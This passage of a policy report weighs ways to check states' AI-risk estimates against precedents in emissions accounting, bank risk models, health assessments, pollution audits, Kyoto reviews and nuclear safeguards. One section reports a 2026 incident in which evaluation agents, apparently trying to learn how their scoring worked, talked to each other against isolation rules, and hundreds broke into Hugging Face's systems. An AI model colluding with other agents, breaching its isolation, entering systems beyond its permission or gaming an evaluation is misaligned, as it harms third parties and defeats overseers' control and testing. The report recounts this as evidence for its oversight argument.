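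### When two honest figures use different definitions

The Post traced at least 59% of the global gap, roughly 5 to 8 billion tonnes a year, to the way countries account for land. Much of that probably reflects a difference in definitions. A team led by Giacomo Grassi put the yearly gap between national land-use reports and global scientific models at 7 billion tonnes, or a fifth of fossil-fuel emissions, according to *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025), a summary from LMU, the Munich university where two of the team work.

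The global models usually count only what people do directly, such as clearing or planting forests. National reports often count everything that happens on "managed land", including the extra growth caused by more carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose a managed forest absorbs 100 units a year, 20 because people replanted it and 80 because of the extra carbon dioxide. The model records 20 and the national report records 100, though neither contains a measurement error.

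Reviewers can remove most of this difference before they judge anyone. Melo (2025) presents the LULUCF Data Hub, an online platform that converts scientific estimates of land-use emissions to the definitions that countries use. The conversion shrinks the average gap for 2000 to 2022 from 7.2 billion tonnes a year to 0.8 billion. The method is still under review, and in September 2026 an anonymous referee of *The LULUCF Data Hub* (2025) called it an important contribution but raised several concerns about how the conversion works. A small global gap could also hide large national errors that cancel each other out.

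Someone who knew only the original gap might have accused dozens of governments of hiding emissions, when most had used a definition that the rules allow. But using a permitted definition doesn't rule out gaming, since a government can still choose its managed-land boundary to gain credits, as under Kyoto. Reviewers of an AI estimate would have to recalculate each state's figure with the same systems included, then ask about any difference that remained.

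Some disagreements would remain after that step. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Grist that Canada's official report omits about 80 Mt of emissions from clear-cutting northern forests because Canada assumes the trees will grow back. Both sides can agree on which forest they are discussing and still disagree about whether it will grow back.

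### Clustering just under a threshold

When a rule rewards figures on one side of a threshold, reviewers can count how many reports fall just above and just below it. Without manipulation, the two counts should be similar. If there are many more reports just on the favourable side, that suggests some of those reporting adjusted their figures to get there.

The World Bank uses a line of this kind to decide which countries are poor enough for its cheapest loans. In 2011 the cut-off was a national income of $1,195 per person. A country that crosses it can lose more than the loans, because other donors treat the cut-off as a signal and give less too, as Knack, Xu and Zou found in *Interactions among donors' aid allocations*. A government near the line therefore has a reason to make its people look slightly poorer than they are.

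Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of deliberate under-reporting by comparing early figures from old printed editions of the World Bank's atlas with heavily revised versions from its current database. The early figures showed a pattern near the cut-off that fits under-reporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. The revised figures did not show this pattern.

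The pattern appeared only in aid-dependent countries, which is good evidence of manipulation because an accident of the data would probably have affected other countries too. However, the result changed somewhat when individual countries were left out, and *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* found no crowding below the cut-off. Manipulation of income data near the cut-off is therefore possible but unproven. The revisions do give negotiators on AI risk a practical reason to keep every first submission, since later corrections could erase the evidence.

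The test would be weak for AI because so few states build frontier systems. If five states reported figures close to the tolerable level, and each figure was equally likely to fall on either side, all five would fall just below it by chance once in 32 times.

An estimate just under the limit would also be hard to interpret, because a limit on tolerable risk is supposed to change what states do. Under a 1% limit, a government might honestly lower its estimate from 1.3% to 0.95% by adding safeguards, then stop because the next one was expensive. A reviewer would need to know whether the final drop came from the safeguards or from a changed assumption about them. Checking for estimates just under the limit would also miss a state that used convenient assumptions to get far below it.

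### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A large bank uses its own model to estimate how much it could lose on its trading in a day, and it must hold more capital when the estimate is higher. Under the usual standard, losses should exceed this estimate, called value at risk, on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the bank's trades are.

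*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these failures at 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 failures per quarter across 497 quarterly observations, which looks accurate. But the estimates were least reliable when a bank had the most to gain from a low one. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' stake) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more failures during that quarter.

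A market crash can produce the same failures without dishonesty. The average number of failures rose from 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis to 1.52 during it. Begley and colleagues therefore allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, and for lasting differences in how well banks model risk.

The remaining innocent explanation was that a bank's model might get worse at the same time as its finances. The researchers tested this using a threshold in the rules. Regulators impose extra scrutiny and higher capital requirements on a bank that has had five or more failures in a year. A bank with four therefore has a lot to lose from one more, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many failures in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five failures may have a slightly worse model than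 a bank with four, but probably not one that fails five times as often.

### Self-scores and outside scores

Every year, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have to score their own ability to detect and control outbreaks. They can also invite outside experts to visit and score many of the same abilities, in what is called a joint external evaluation. Tsai and Katz's *Measuring Global Health Security* compared the two sets of scores for 32 countries and found that the outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale.

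A larger study by WHO staff found a smaller difference. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, matched 108 pairs of assessments from 93 states between 2016 and 2023. The self-scores averaged 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale.

Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, compared countries' self-evaluations with 74 external evaluations and found that large gaps were more common in countries with strong civil liberties. One might expect the opposite if governments were inflating their scores on purpose, since the gaps should then be largest where the press and public are least able to check the scores. Once Tsai and Turbat adjusted for human development, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, civil liberties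 had no significant effect, but countries with higher development had about 3.2 times the odds of a large gap. They concluded that the gaps arose mainly because countries and evaluators read the criteria differently.

The gap may not be closely linked to development, since Bishowkarma and colleagues found almost the same average gap in high-income countries (11.0 points) as in low-income ones (11.5). But they agree that interpretation matters. An official may give a country credit for having a laboratory network, while a visiting team wants to see it work.

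The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23, as WHO revised both questionnaires and brought their criteria closer together. By the end, 25 of the 28 matched scores showed no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because different countries took part in each period, the earliest questionnaire used another scoring system, and the last period had only 22 evaluations, too few to detect small differences. Still, vague criteria probably caused much of the original gap. Some governments may have knowingly chosen the generous interpretation, but clearer criteria make that harder too.

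An outside score can also be wrong. Bishowkarma and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for this kind of capacity and that the result depends on who is on the visiting team. Studies found no clear association between either set of scores and how countries fared against COVID-19, so two assessors can agree and both miss what matters in an emergency.

### What can stand in for a catastrophe

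An AI method could use outside scores in a similar way, by having a second team test the same model. Both teams would need identical settings, because a different token budget or harness can change a score more than any bias among the testers. Peer comparison could also work if reviewers compared the values inside the estimates. For example, two states that rely on the same developer's online service should not assume very different chances of getting past its safeguards. However, if every state with a frontier industry wanted low figures, their estimates could agree and still all be too low.

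Outcomes would correct the final estimate too slowly, as the invented example showed. If the true risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 300 years without one would still be about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Ruling out a 1% annual risk at the usual 95% confidence level would take roughly three centuries without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, because a state that had estimated 0.5% could say it had been unlucky.

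Reviewers could ask states to predict smaller events that happen often enough to count. Safeguard failures are the most promising. Suppose a state assumes, as in the invented example earlier, that 20% of attackers get past its developers' safeguards. An outside team makes 50 attempts under agreed rules, so about 10 should succeed. If the 20% is right, 15 or more would succeed about 6% of the time, so that result would suggest the estimate is too low but could be luck. Twenty or more would succeed only about once in 1,000 times. These odds assume the attempts are independent. If one trick accounts for 18 of the 20 successes, the team has found one serious flaw, which the developer may be able to fix, and has learned much less about the average attacker.

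States could also forecast evaluation results. Before testing a new model, a state would name, for each test, a score that it thought the model had a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. If the forecasts were sound, about two of 40 results would exceed these scores. Six or more would do so only 1.4% of the time if the results were independent. But an unexpectedly capable model could exceed the scores on many tests at once, much as many banks' risk models failed in the same quarter during the financial crisis. A reviewer would therefore check how accurate other states' forecasts were for the same model, and whether one state's errors grew when its risk estimate was close to the tolerable level.

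Incident counts are the easiest of these predictions to misread. A state with good monitoring will find more incidents than a state that hardly looks, so a rising count may mean that a state's monitoring has improved. Counts are comparable only if states monitor in similar ways and report how many systems they watched and for how long.

None of these checks can test estimates of the catastrophe itself. A state could predict its safeguard failures perfectly and still choose a convenient value for the chance that an attacker with a model's help causes mass deaths. Once reviewers started checking the testable values, a government that wanted a low figure would have more reason to choose optimistic values for the ones nobody can test.

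### What the Hugging Face investigation revealed

An incident in 2026 illustrates what outside investigators can learn. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. The evaluation involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed more at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked than at stealing the answers.

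METR's findings show that an outside check can test an assumption that would otherwise go into a risk estimate unexamined. If a state had assumed that agents stay isolated during evaluation, the findings would have shown that the assumption failed in at least one large test. They are not evidence of gaming, because no state had submitted an estimate that they could confirm or contradict.

METR's details also matter for how a state should record such an event. A state could count it as one incident, because there was one break-in, or as 700, because that many agents took part. It might also classify the attack as cheating in tests, and so as a problem with evaluations, even though the agents had got into a real company's systems. Reviewers who received only a yearly total would not know about these choices.

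The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own agents, and METR's findings came more than five weeks after that. If the victim had not noticed the break-in, or had kept quiet about it, outsiders might have had nothing to investigate. Findings about what hundreds of agents wrote to one another also depend on logs, which the developer usually holds. A single incident, however well documented, gives almost no information about how often such incidents happen.

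### When to open an inquiry

No single test is enough to accuse a state, but several together could justify an inquiry. The two invented states below use the formula from the earlier example, with a tolerable level of 1%, and both report an added yearly risk of 0.8%.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in the year before the limit applied | 8% | 0.8% |
| Uplift value | Cut from 2.6 to 1.4 | 1.4 in both years |
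| Share passing safeguards | Cut from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.2 in both years |
| New evidence for any change | None | No change to explain |
| Outside attempts that got past the safeguards | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Risk estimate using that result | 1.6% | 0.96% |

State A changed two values in its own favour in the year when a low figure became useful, and offered no new evidence for either change. The outside test then contradicted one of the values, and correcting it puts the state over the limit. An honest government could have chosen the same values, perhaps because a new, more optimistic panel took over that year. Reviewers could fairly ask who proposed the new values, what alternatives the officials calculated, and whether they saw the totals before choosing.

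State B's figure is just as low and even closer to the limit once corrected, and a rival that used an uplift of 2.6 would calculate four times the risk. But B chose its values before the limit existed and kept them afterwards. If its 20% success rate is right, 12 or more successes in 50 attempts would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. Critics may be right that B's uplift of 1.4 is too low, and they should argue for a higher one when the parties next discuss the value that every state should use, but they would have no grounds for an inquiry into B's motives.

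## Which forms of review have made reports more truthful?

Reviewers can run all the tests described above and still not report what they find. Whether they do depends partly on who chooses and pays them, and the best evidence on this comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories have had to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, takes samples of waste water and chimney gas, and sends the results to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

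The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

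The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

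Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |

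The first row shows the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit and the share that the colleges found to be within it. Under the old system, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limit, and the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%.

The backchecks ruled out the innocent explanation for readings just under the limit, that factories had cleaned up only as far as the law required. Under the old system, the colleges found that 59% of particulate readings exceeded the limit, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Auditors who made up a reading apparently preferred one just inside the limit because it would attract little attention. Auditors still reported too many such readings under the new system, so the reform reduced false reporting but did not end it.

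Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so the result isn't explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191, against a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimated difference, which drops to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They believe those readings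 are genuine because the same plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

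### Which part of the reform worked?

Plants in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, backchecks or the bonus each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors with higher pay but no backchecks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still hired the auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business, even with some backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to skip the sampling.

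There is some weaker evidence for two of the parts. In the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system fell gradually. It jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, and there was no such jump in the old system. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so another change at that time could have contributed.

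Auditors in the old system did not expect backchecks, but an auditor's reports became more accurate after the colleges had visited one of that auditor's clients. This finding, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, suggests that auditors respond to the risk of a recheck even when the client still pays them.

More frequent official inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also reports preliminary results from a second trial, which raised government inspections from about two a year per plant to four. The regulator cited more plants for violations and threatened more of them with closure, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

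### Would it work for states?

Several conditions that helped in Gujarat would be missing from an AI treaty. Gujarat's regulator could force a factory to accept an auditor and could have its electricity cut off, but no institution has that power over a state with a frontier AI industry.

Pollution is also a physical quantity that a second team can measure ten days later. A second team could repeat a test of an AI model, but it could not measure the chance that the model's help leads to a catastrophe. Backchecks would therefore improve the test results that go into a risk estimate but leave many of its parameters as uncertain as before.

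Random assignment of reviewers is harder with few participants. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If five states build frontier systems, and most qualified testers work for those states or their developers, a random draw could easily give a state a close ally or its main rival as reviewer.

In a typical year, about 30% of plants also skipped the audit and sent in no report, although the law required one, and the new system did not significantly change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that skipped it. They caution that their results cover only two years, and that in the longer run the people doing the backchecks might begin to collude with the auditors.

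### Kyoto's adjustments and suspensions

States have occasionally let outside reviewers overrule their reports. Under the Kyoto Protocol, teams of international experts reviewed each developed country's emissions inventory every year and could replace a government's number with their own. The experts who assessed forest reference levels could only recommend changes.

Reviewers could replace a country's emissions estimate if it was incomplete or did not follow the agreed methods. The treaty called this an adjustment. The country first had a chance to correct the problem. If it failed to, the reviewers calculated a substitute, which had to be conservative so that it would not understate emissions. For land use, the UNFCCC secretariat proposed using a basic method and then multiplying the result by a "conservativeness factor". For example, if the basic method gave emissions of 100 units and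 the factor was 1.1, the country would have to account for 110.

The rule worked as a conservative default. Reviewers didn't have to show that a government had meant to understate its emissions, and the government could avoid the unfavourable number by documenting a better one. Kazakhstan's case is one of the few in which adjustments came before the treaty's compliance body. They affected its 2017 estimates for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, according to Climate Case Chart's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The rule could have worked even if few adjustments were made, because a country that corrected its figures in time would never have received one.

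The compliance body could also suspend a country from Kyoto's trading mechanisms, through which countries bought and sold the right to emit. It suspended Greece in April 2008, the first such ruling since the protocol took effect in 2005, The Irish Times reported in *Greece suspended from carbon trading*.

The problem in Greece was administrative. In the first half of 2007, Greece moved the technical work on its inventory from a contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 it had given part of that work to a new contractor. The reviewers did not get to meet the staff who were taking over, and could not tell whether the old team had passed on what it knew. An inventory due in April 2007 arrived in November.

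The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) barred Greece from emissions trading until it could show that its reporting system would keep working through changes of staff. The decision contains no finding that Greece understated its emissions. Greece had submitted its next inventory by the deadline, two days before the ruling, but eight of the nine voting members of the committee's enforcement branch decided that this was not enough.

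Greece regained its rights on 13 November, after seven months. By then, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), ministry staff were to stay involved throughout the new contractor's five-year term. The ministry had also named deputies to cover for people who left and set up an archive for the inventory data. Reviewers who visited Greece judged its 2008 inventory considerably better than earlier ones. The suspension may have sped up these improvements, but it wasn't their only cause, because Greece had already reported progress on its new system at a hearing in March, before the suspension began.

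The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven countries, with Ukraine appearing twice. The cases against Lithuania and Romania also concerned whether the country's reporting system met the rules. Croatia's case was closer to gaming a baseline, because it had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a concession it won under the parent climate convention. The committee ruled in 2009 that the Kyoto Protocol did not allow this, and Croatia recovered its trading rights in 2012 after it gave up the extra tonnes.

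Losing the right to trade mattered most to countries with emission rights to sell and little to countries that did not plan to trade. Any country could also leave the treaty, as Canada did in 2012. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, finds that Kyoto's attempt to keep politics out of the process by having neutral experts apply fixed rules independently of governments only partly succeeded between 2008 and 2012.

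It is harder to say whether the reviews made the figures more accurate. The discussion paper *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* estimates that reviewing about 40 countries took some 4,000 working days a year. A review that included a visit to the country took about 150 working days, and one done from the UN's offices in Bonn took about 83. These estimates are rough because only 46 of about 200 people answered the survey they are based on.

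The paper then compared each country's figures for 2008 across five successive submissions. Outside land use, most changes were between 0.03% and 3%, and countries revised figures downwards about as often as upwards. National totals typically have an uncertainty of 3% to 8%, so the reviews made no clear difference to them. Land-use figures changed much more. The paper recommends a simpler, cheaper review that spends less time on small issues.

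This result has at least two possible explanations. Inventories may already have been good by 2007, when the data begin, perhaps because governments knew that reviewers were coming. Or the reviews may have missed errors, because the experts checked whether countries had followed the agreed methods but did not compare the results with independent measurements. A country that uses the same permitted but inaccurate method every year will also report a stable total. The paper has no comparison group of countries without reviews, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

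### Joint Implementation's two tracks

Greece's suspension also barred it from Joint Implementation. Under this Kyoto scheme, a developed country could buy credits from projects that cut emissions in another developed country and use them to help meet its own target.

Joint Implementation had two routes for approving credits. A host country that met all of the Kyoto Protocol's reporting requirements could check the emissions cuts itself and issue the credits. Under the other route, an international committee supervised the checks and accredited the auditors who carried them out.

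Host countries approved about 97% of Joint Implementation credits themselves. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, concluded that about three-quarters of all credits probably did not represent emission cuts that the scheme had caused. Using credits in place of real cuts may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

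The treaty guarded against worthless credits by requiring a host country to give up one unit of its own allowance for every credit it issued. Suppose a country may emit 100 units, emits 99 and issues 5 worthless credits. Its allowance falls to 95, so it has to cut or buy 4 units. But a country that emits only 60 still has 35 units to spare after issuing the same credits. Russia and Ukraine, which issued most of the credits, had units to spare because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

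Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF₆, two industrial gases with an extremely strong warming effect. Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying the gas cost far less than the credits were worth, so a plant could profit by producing more waste gas and destroying it. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Schneider and Kollmuss found that all such Russian projects raised their waste-gas production to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits.

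The plants may well have destroyed every tonne they claimed, but their baseline was false because much of the gas would not have existed without the credits. An auditor who checked only the measurements would have missed this.

These results support international supervision, but they don't measure its effect, because the international route produced too few credits for a good comparison and countries and projects were not assigned to the two routes at random. Germany also approved its own projects, but the Stockholm study rated most of its credits as sound. Germany had a demanding target and fewer units to spare, so it would have lost something by issuing worthless credits. Self-approval seems to have done the most damage where governments lost nothing by issuing such credits.

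### EU fines for misreported statistics

EU governments report their deficits and debts twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A deficit above 3% of national output can lead to sanctions, which gives a government near that limit a reason to understate its deficit.

For years Eurostat could do little about misreported deficits except object to them. It established in 2004 that Greece had understated its deficits, and it published reservations about Greek figures five times in the following years. In 2005 the member states declined to give it the power to audit national accounts. Then, in October 2009, a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of output to 12.5%, and later revisions took it above 15%. The recession explains some of that change, but Greece also revised its deficit for 2008, which had already ended, from 5.0% to 7.7%. The European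 Commission concluded in January 2010 that the problems included deliberate misreporting and political interference.

Member states responded by letting Eurostat examine the underlying public accounts. In 2011 they adopted fines of up to 0.2% of national output for a euro-area state that misrepresents its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence.

In 2015, Spain received the first of these fines, €18.93 million, because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. Spain challenged the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2017. Serious negligence was enough for a fine, so nobody had to prove that the government in Madrid had intended to deceive Eurostat. The ruling also confirmed that a state can be liable for bad data from one of its regions. An AI treaty could apply the same principle to figures that a state receives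 from its developers.

Austria's fine followed in 2018. It had to pay €26.82 million because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debts.

The fines were small for countries of this size, and Spain's was roughly a hundredth of the maximum. The fines also punished errors that had already come to light, so they are weak evidence of whether Eurostat can find hidden ones. A state that expects a fine may be less willing to report its own mistakes. Two cases can't show how many other governments became more careful.

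Greek figures improved after 2010, and Eurostat began to accept them without reservations. But this followed several simultaneous changes, including the arrival of a new head of the statistics office, Andreas Georgiou, and close supervision by Greece's lenders. Georgiou then spent years in court, accused of exaggerating the 2009 deficit. A Greek court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by his office's board. Officials who report unwelcome numbers may need protection from their own governments, which the EU's fines did not provide.

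### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had a harder problem than the reviewers in the cases so far, who all knew which factory, project or account they were supposed to check.

Iraq promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found no cause for alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors did not enter.

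The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all the country's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors mostly measured declared material at declared sites. Such measurements can reveal that a state has removed uranium from a known store, but even more accurate ones would not have revealed a separate supply built elsewhere.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must describe much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can go to other buildings on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also swab surfaces for the tiny traces that enrichment leaves, which are difficult to remove. The agency compares what it finds with satellite images, trade data and other outside information.

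South Korea's case suggests that the wider duties can lead states to disclose hidden work. In 2004, the year its protocol came into force, South Korea disclosed that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in an undeclared laser experiment in 2000. It did so while preparing the broader declaration that the protocol required, before inspectors had found the experiment.

The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse to sign it or stop applying it. Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021. No one can say how many secret programmes the protocol has prevented or missed.

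An AI risk estimate has the same gap if reviewers see only the systems a state lists. They could repeat every test and recalculate every parameter without learning that a military laboratory had trained another model. Swabs would not help, because training a model leaves no chemical trace to collect.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five features of review by how well the evidence supports them, not by how much each would matter in an AI treaty.

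| Rank | Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone independent rechecks the data | Part of the Gujarat package; auditors in the old system also improved after a recheck | The separate evidence is tentative |
| 2 | The reporter does not pick the reviewer | Part of the Gujarat package | No test of this feature alone |
| 3 | The reporter does not pay the reviewer | Part of the Gujarat package | Unlikely to work if the reporter still picks |
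| 4 | A bad finding is costly | The dirtiest Gujarat plants cleaned up most; Greece repaired its inventory system | Nobody varied the penalties at random |
| 5 | Review covers undeclared activity | Iraq before the reform, South Korea after it | A few historical cases |

The top three all rest on the same randomised experiment, so the differences between them are small. Rechecking ranks first because it also has some separate evidence. Choice of reviewer ranks above payment because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, a factory that can choose its auditor will still look for a favourable one even if a central fund pays. British inspectors take test cars from hire fleets, so the manufacturer doesn't choose the car either.

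Penalties for bad findings rank lower because the evidence for them is indirect. In Gujarat, the heaviest polluters faced the harshest penalties and cleaned up most, but they also had the most room to improve. Extra visits without quick penalties did little in the inspection trial, which also suggests that penalties matter, though the trial's results were preliminary. The size of a penalty may matter less than its certainty. Greece lost its trading rights for only seven months, and the EU's fines were tiny compared with a national budget, but both penalties followed from rules that those states had accepted in advance.

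Coverage of undeclared activity comes last only because nobody can run a trial in which some states hide weapons programmes and others don't, but the argument for it hardly needs one. In Iraq, the reviewers worked for an international agency that the government neither chose nor paid directly, and they measured the declared material themselves. They still missed the weapons programme because Iraq hadn't declared it.

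## What would deter states from understating AI risk?

When a reviewer finds a convenient assumption, a state has little reason to change its behaviour unless the finding costs it something. Suppose a state keeps whatever it gained from a low figure even after reviewers expose it, perhaps because its developers have already released the model that a higher figure would have held back. Gaming then pays whenever:

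gain > chance of detection × penalty.

If a state would gain $10 billion by understating AI risk, a 20% chance of detection deters it only if the penalty is above $50 billion. With a 50% chance, a penalty above $20 billion is enough.

If reviewers can also take away the gain, the penalty can be lower, just above 40 in the first case and just above 10 in the second. It still can't be zero, because a state that only has to correct its figure when caught is no worse off than if it had been honest, and it gains whenever reviewers miss the understatement.

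A state that games its estimate has also broken no rule, so there may be nothing to punish. Kyoto's adjustments suggest a way around this, because they could replace a government's figure whatever its motive. A substitute figure works as a penalty if it is worse for the state than the figure it would have reported honestly.

The states with the most dangerous systems are likely to be the hardest to punish. Other governments would have to act against a country whose chips, models or markets they rely on, and they might decide not to. If they impose a penalty only half the time, it has to be twice as large to have the same deterrent effect.

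A powerful state can also leave the treaty. If membership is worth 30 to a state, it will quit rather than accept a penalty of 40, so the most that others can credibly threaten is 30. If gaming the estimate gains the state 10, deterring it takes a more than one-in-three chance that reviewers detect it, or more than two in three if governments impose only half the penalties. Threatening more than 30 can't make up for weak detection. Some penalties would also hurt the countries that impose them. For example, cutting a state off from shared warnings about AI incidents would leave everyone less safe.

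### Random checks

Reviewers can't examine every model and assumption in full, so they have to decide how often to check. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break the rules and the other chooses whether to inspect.

Suppose the state has the same gain of 10, the penalty is 50, and a full review always finds gaming. The state then does better by being honest if reviewers check more than 20% of reports, and by gaming if they check fewer. Suppose also that doing a review lowers the reviewers' payoff by 1 and catching a state raises it by 10. They will then check only if they think there is at least a 10% chance of finding gaming. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the reviewers check 20% of reports and the state games 10% of the time.

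Doubling the penalty to 100 does not reduce gaming in this model. Checking 10% of reports is now enough to make the state indifferent between gaming and reporting honestly, so the reviewers check half as often. The state still games 10% of the time, because that rate depends on what a review costs the reviewers and what a discovery is worth to them.

The result changes if the reviewers commit to a rate in advance. If they announce that they will check 21% of reports at random, and the state believes them, the expected penalty is 10.5 and the state has no reason to game the method. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out the advantage of such a commitment in the 1960s, in research on arms control inspections. But reviewers would then spend money on checks that find nothing, and governments would be tempted to cut the reviewers' budget. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the number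 of checks and their funding, while still having the reports chosen at random.

### Conservative defaults

A treaty can also reduce the gain from gaming by leaving states fewer values to choose. In the invented formula for biological risk, convenient choices reduced the estimate from 8% a year to 0.48%, a 17-fold difference. Suppose the treaty sets uplift at 2.6 unless a state can document a lower value, and requires every system to count. A state without such evidence can then choose only the share of attackers who get past its safeguards, between 0.2 and 0.5:

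20 × 0.005 × 1.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.032, or 3.2%

20 × 0.005 × 1.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.08, or 8%.

The highest estimate is now only 2.5 times the lowest, and both are above the invented tolerable level of 1%. To get below that level with the default uplift, a state would have to show that no more than 6.25% of attackers get through. It could show this at the usual 95% confidence level if an outside team made 47 independent attempts and all of them failed. A state could therefore still lower its figure, but only with better safeguards or better evidence about them.

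The default overstates the risk of a state whose risk really is low. Suppose its true uplift is 1.4 and 20% of attackers get past its safeguards. Its true added risk is 0.8%, but it has to report 3.2% and restrict development that the treaty was meant to allow.

This state could escape by documenting an uplift of 1.5 or less, but that would be expensive. The 153-person trial behind the uplift values found an uplift of 1.42, with an interval reaching 2.62. Such intervals usually narrow with the square root of the number of participants, so a new trial that also found 1.42 would need about 19,000 people to bring the top of its interval down to 1.5. If the new trial found 1.1, about 600 people would be enough, which is still four times as many as in the original. States whose uplift is just under the limit would bear most of the cost, because they would need the largest trials to show it.

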